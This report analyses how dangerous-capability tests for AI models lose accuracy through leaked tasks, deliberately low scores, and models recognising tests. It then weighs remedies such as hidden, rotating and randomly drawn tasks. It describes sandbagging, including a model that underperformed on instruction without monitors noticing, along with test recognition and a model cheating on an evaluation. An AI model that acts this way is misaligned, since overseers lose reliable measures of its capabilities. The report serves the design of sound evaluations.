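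All these forecasts assume that the large set of queries comes from the same source as the small one. If two teams write queries in the same way, they should get roughly similar forecasts, although a line fitted to only ten extreme values could shift with another sample. If one team writes naive questions and the other writes elaborate jailbreaks, their forecasts will differ because each team will correctly forecast the results for its own kind of query. The teams can't use the calculation to settle which set better represents a real attacker.

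The researchers also tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They think the method would extend to the billions of queries that a popular model receives, but a direct check would be too expensive. They also assumed that attackers don't adapt, which matters more for worst-case testing. Someone who studies a refusal and writes a better prompt, or who builds a new scaffold, is no longer drawing from the original set. Jones and colleagues suggest running the forecasts on live traffic so that a developer can update them as users' behaviour changes.

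## Whether a fixed test stays informative once decisions depend on it

Like attackers, developers adapt. Once a score on a fixed test can delay a release, they have a stake in how their models do and a reason to learn what the test contains. A floor test is useful only if its score still tracks capability under that pressure.

Tasks that leak into a model's training data raise its score. Developers who want a model to score below a danger threshold have a reason to lower its score, by using weak elicitation or training the model to do badly on the test. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it, which can raise or lower the score.

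### Tasks that models have seen before

Suppose a model succeeds at a share s of tasks it has never seen, and a share λ of the test has leaked. If the model can reproduce the answer to every leaked task, its score will be:

λ + (1 − λ)s

With s = 40% and λ = 20%, the score is 52%, which crosses a danger threshold of 50%. A leak is a serious fault in a floor test because the score may no longer be a lower bound.

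The clearest evidence of leaks comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers long used to compare models. For each problem, the model gets a description of a fault in a public software project, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February audit in which the company had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem across 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. The Google model did this for one problem when given only its identification number.

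The audit also found faults that push scores down. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of them were flawed, mostly because the tests required details or features that the description left out. OpenAI chose these problems because models often failed them, so the rate doesn't apply to the other 362. But the flawed problems number at least 82, or about 16% of the full set. If a model that hadn't seen the answers couldn't solve any of those 82, its score could be at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

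The two faults also interact, because a leak can supply what a flawed problem leaves out. One test required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description did not specify. GPT-5.2 recalled the name from the project's release notes and solved the problem. This was one of 31 problems it solved that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training, and stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI did not estimate how many points came from memory.

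OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. A model that failed every broken task could have scored at most about 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of them had tests so loose that an incomplete repair could pass.

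Neither benchmark measures a dangerous capability. ExploitBench comes closer, because it tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench without its production safeguards. OpenAI worried that models had learned about old flaws in training, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws from June to August 2026 in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% on the second version, and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, down from 78.5% on the original.

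Memory may not explain all of this drop. OpenAI notes that some of the new flaws may not allow the kind of attack the test requires. It also attributes Sol's 5.5% to a limit of 300 turns, and reports 11.5% for a run that hit fewer limits. The sample is only 20 flaws, so Astra's success rate on similar ones could be anywhere from about 18% to 60%. A remembered attack is also still dangerous to anyone who hasn't installed the update, so the old score may be a fair measure of the threat to systems that haven't been updated, though a poor one for those that have.

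Leaks sometimes change a score very little. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected the model's result on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, after discovering 11 questions that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

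### Reasons to score low

Developers gain from a low score when a high one brings restrictions. Leaked tasks raise the score and efforts to score low reduce it, so each can make the other harder to detect. Suppose a model's true success rate is 55%. If leaked tasks add 8 points and weak elicitation removes 15, the published score will be 48%, just under a threshold of 50%.

Weak elicitation doesn't require dishonesty, since a team may stop looking for better prompts once the score is comfortably low. Training against the test is more deliberate. A developer that trained its model to fail the 200 official tasks would get the same low score as one that removed the dangerous ability altogether, but its model would keep the ability for similar tasks.

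Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 vehicles sold in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, had such software, and that in normal driving they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. Volkswagen admitted to fitting it in 11 million vehicles worldwide, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s response to the “dieselgate” scandal* (2019).

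The laboratory test was highly repeatable, so another laboratory that followed it would have passed the same cars. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that US regulators uncovered Volkswagen's software after independent analysis. The European Commission's research centre had already reported in 2011 that cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory, four years before anyone publicly explained the gap.

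Manufacturers also tuned cars to the test in ways that regulators knew about, for example through tyre pressure and the temperature at which the test was run. The European Court of Auditors gives estimates of carbon dioxide emissions from new cars, in grams per kilometre:

| Year | Official test | On the road | Excess on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2016 | 118 | 165 | 40% |

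The official figure fell by almost 31% and the road figure by about 9%. The old test was also unrealistic in other ways, so tuning doesn't account for the whole difference. But a regulator who had measured the 7% gap in 2001 and kept correcting for only that much would have badly underestimated the road figure by 2016.

### Testing cars on the road

After the scandal, the European Union kept laboratory testing, but with a more realistic driving cycle, and added a compulsory test on public roads. In the road test, a car carries portable measuring equipment through urban, rural and motorway traffic. This test is less repeatable because no two trips are alike, so *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) sets boundary conditions to prevent anyone from forcing a pass or a fail through extreme driving.

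The regulation also allows higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory. The laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides from a diesel car is 80 milligrams per kilometre. The road limit started at 2.1 times that figure, or 168 milligrams, to give manufacturers time to adapt. It then fell to 114.4 milligrams, which is still above the laboratory limit because portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory's.

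Even the looser limit had an effect. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car available in Germany had met it, whereas diesels built to the two previous standards averaged around 800 and 450 milligrams. But the European Court of Auditors warns that manufacturers may now tune cars to the road test, which leaves out aggressive driving and temperatures below −7°C. To limit this, the new system includes surprise tests, tests outside the normal conditions, and tests by interested third parties, although the cost may deter them.

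Manufacturers must also declare every strategy their cars use to control emissions, and leaving one out is itself a breach. An AI standard could likewise require developers to declare any training or data filtering aimed at an ability that the test measures. Inspectors would then have to prove only that a developer had left something out, which is easier than proving that it meant to deceive.

### Models that recognise a test

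Volkswagen had to write software to detect a test, but a language model may learn to detect one without anyone intending it. In *EvalDetectBench*, a study with two authors from AISI, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked the models which kind each record was.

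The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a model given one record from a test and one from elsewhere would rate the test record as more test-like roughly 76% to 89% of the time. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best. Li and colleagues had to choose the questions separately for each model, because a single fixed set would have understated the ability to recognize tests by up to 0.08. Measurements of this ability therefore depend on elicitation, as measurements of other abilities do.

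A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report in which the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Such counts are a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that reducing that model's recognition of tests made it modestly more cooperative with misuse, with limited effects elsewhere.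 *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a more cautious outside evaluator, which declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable.

Most of this work concerns how a model chooses to behave, and it is less clear how recognizing a test affects capability scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to underperform on tests, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. This does not show that Astra underperforms unasked. Recognizing a test can also raise a score, because the model may look for a way to cheat, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

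### Comparing official tasks with fresh ones

A tester can check for leaked answers, and for training that lowers a model's score on the test, by giving the model both the official tasks and new tasks of the same kind. If the model scores 60% on the official tasks and 40% on the new ones, it has probably seen some of the answers. If it scores 20% on the official tasks and 50% on the new ones, something has lowered its performance specifically on the official tasks.

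This comparison needs many tasks. With 200 tasks in each set and success rates near 50%, the difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, so smaller effects could go unnoticed. The new tasks also have to be about as hard as the old ones, and OpenAI could not guarantee this for its 20 recent browser flaws. Even if the two scores match, both may be too low because elicitation was weak or the model recognized that it was being tested.

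### Hidden tests and NIST's programme

The simplest way to prevent leaks is to keep the tasks secret. NIST does this in the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme it launched in July 2026. Organisations can supply a private dataset with a task to perform on it, or submit a model. NIST acts as a neutral host and publishes each model's scores with their uncertainty. It plans to expand the programme in four phases and eventually run hundreds of tests.

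NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the three initial tests. All of them give a model text and images and ask for an answer in text:

| Subject | Trials | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety events in images | 3,000 | A weighted cost of detection errors |

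None of these is a dangerous-capability test, so the programme shows only how a government could run hidden tests. NIST's *FAQs* warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new data. It also says NIST protects the submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that isn't secret.

Hiding the tasks makes it much harder to train a model on them to raise or lower its score. If the host also runs the test, the developer can't choose a weak protocol, although the host's protocol may suit the model badly. But the tasks stay hidden only if the host controls the computers that run the model, because sending them through the developer's online service reveals them to the developer. Secrecy also does little to stop a model from recognizing tests, because it can detect that a task looks like a test without having seen that particular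 task.

If a test is secret, only its owner can repeat it. The owner can run it on the same model every month and show that the score is stable, but nobody else can check that the tasks are sound. OpenAI could find the flaws in SWE-bench Verified because the benchmark was public. A hidden test with as many flaws would give stable scores that were too low, and outsiders could not tell. The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 has the same problem.

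### Rotating, random and reviewed tests

A standards body can limit this cost in several ways:

| Method | Who can repeat the exact test | What other laboratories can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating tasks | The owner at first, and everyone after the tasks retire | Check old scores and find faulty tasks |
| Random draws from a published specification | The owner, and others if it releases the draw | Run an equivalent test at any time |
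| Trusted outside reviewers | The owner and the reviewers | Rely on the reviewers' report |

With rotating tasks, the owner keeps this year's set secret and publishes last year's. It can publish a digital fingerprint of the new set before scoring any models, so that anyone can later confirm that the tasks didn't change. Outsiders can eventually reproduce the results in full, but perhaps only after a model has been on sale for months. Publishing old tasks also isn't safe for every subject. A retired hacking exercise may do little harm, but detailed questions and answers about biological weapons would still be dangerous.

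Drawing tasks at random from a specification keeps more reproducibility from the start. A specification might call for 200 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed in the past 90 days in any of ten named programs. Any laboratory could draw its own sample. If a model's true success rate is 50%, two laboratories' scores will differ by less than about 10 points in 95% of cases, even though neither uses the other's tasks. A developer who wanted to train a model to score low would have to suppress the ability across the whole specification, which is closer to removing it. As with the road test for cars, though, a specification has limits, and a model could still be dangerous just outside them.

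The developer must not be able to keep drawing new sets of tasks until it gets a result it likes. A model with a true success rate of 52% has about a 26% chance of scoring below 50% on 200 tasks. With five independent draws, the chance of at least one score below 50% rises to about 78%. A standard could prevent this by counting only the first draw or by combining the results of all draws.

Outside review suits subjects too dangerous to publish. Reviewers would read the hidden tasks, look for faults and rerun some of the scores on the owner's machines. A few named people could then reproduce the results, and everyone else would have to trust them. Good review also takes a lot of labour. OpenAI's audit of 138 problems, with six engineers per problem, required at least 828 separate reviews. Each extra reader also raises the risk of a leak. If 20 people see the tasks and each has a 1% chance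 of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%.

A standards body could combine these methods, for example by drawing tasks at random, having reviewers check them, and publishing those that are safe to release once they are no longer in use. The hardest part may be producing enough good tasks, since experts who review hundreds of problems still miss faults, as happened with SWE-bench Verified even though three experts had checked every problem.

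### Whether expert probing escapes these problems

Expert probing avoids some of these problems. Experts can invent tasks during the assessment, so a remembered answer is less likely to help, and a developer can't train a model to fail a task nobody has thought of. Experts can also test for abilities that a benchmark doesn't cover. ExploitBench specifies which flaw the model should attack, but OpenAI reports that expert-led assessments found that Astra, without its safeguards, could exploit previously unknown flaws in well-protected browsers.

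Expert probing doesn't remove the developer's incentives, however. The developer may give the experts too little time, or a version of the model that differs from the one it sells. A team that tests the same company's models every year will also develop habits that the company can learn. The model's ability to recognize a test may be harder to deal with, since an expert's session in an isolated environment can look as artificial as a benchmark. Someone with enough at stake can still try to exploit these weaknesses, though probing makes that harder, much as road tests did for cars.

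Car inspectors can take an ordinary car from the road and test it without warning the manufacturer, but this defence works less well for AI. An inspector could open a customer account and test the public version of a model, which might reveal that it differs from the version the developer submitted. But a public model may refuse dangerous requests, as the released version of Astra does with advanced hacking tasks, so the surprise test would reveal little about what the model could do without its safeguards.

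### Comparing scores with later findings

Researchers can check directly whether a floor test has stopped working by recording each model's score and comparing it with what experts later achieve with the same model. Records of carbon dioxide emissions from cars allow a similar comparison, with official and road results for every year from 2001 to 2016. For AI, researchers would want records from before and after the score began to affect releases.

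If the floor test still tracked capability, experts would still tend to achieve more with models that scored higher. Suppose the correlation between test scores and expert results (1 is perfect, 0 is none) fell from 0.9 to 0.5 after a law made decisions depend on the test. With ten models before the law and ten after, a change at least that large would happen by chance about 8% of the time, and with 20 in each group, less than 1%.

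Researchers would have to separate the effect of the law from ordinary progress in elicitation, which can widen the gap between the two results even if every developer is honest. They could give each model a second, unannounced test with similar tasks and no consequences. If scores on the official test fell relative to the unannounced one after the law took effect, pressure from the law would be a more likely cause than better elicitation.

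The study would also need experts to probe models that scored low. A regulator that sends only high scorers to the experts will miss the cases in which a developer has pushed the score down. A two-tier standard might include random probes of low scorers, which would supply some of this data, though at seven a year, reaching 20 models would take about three years.
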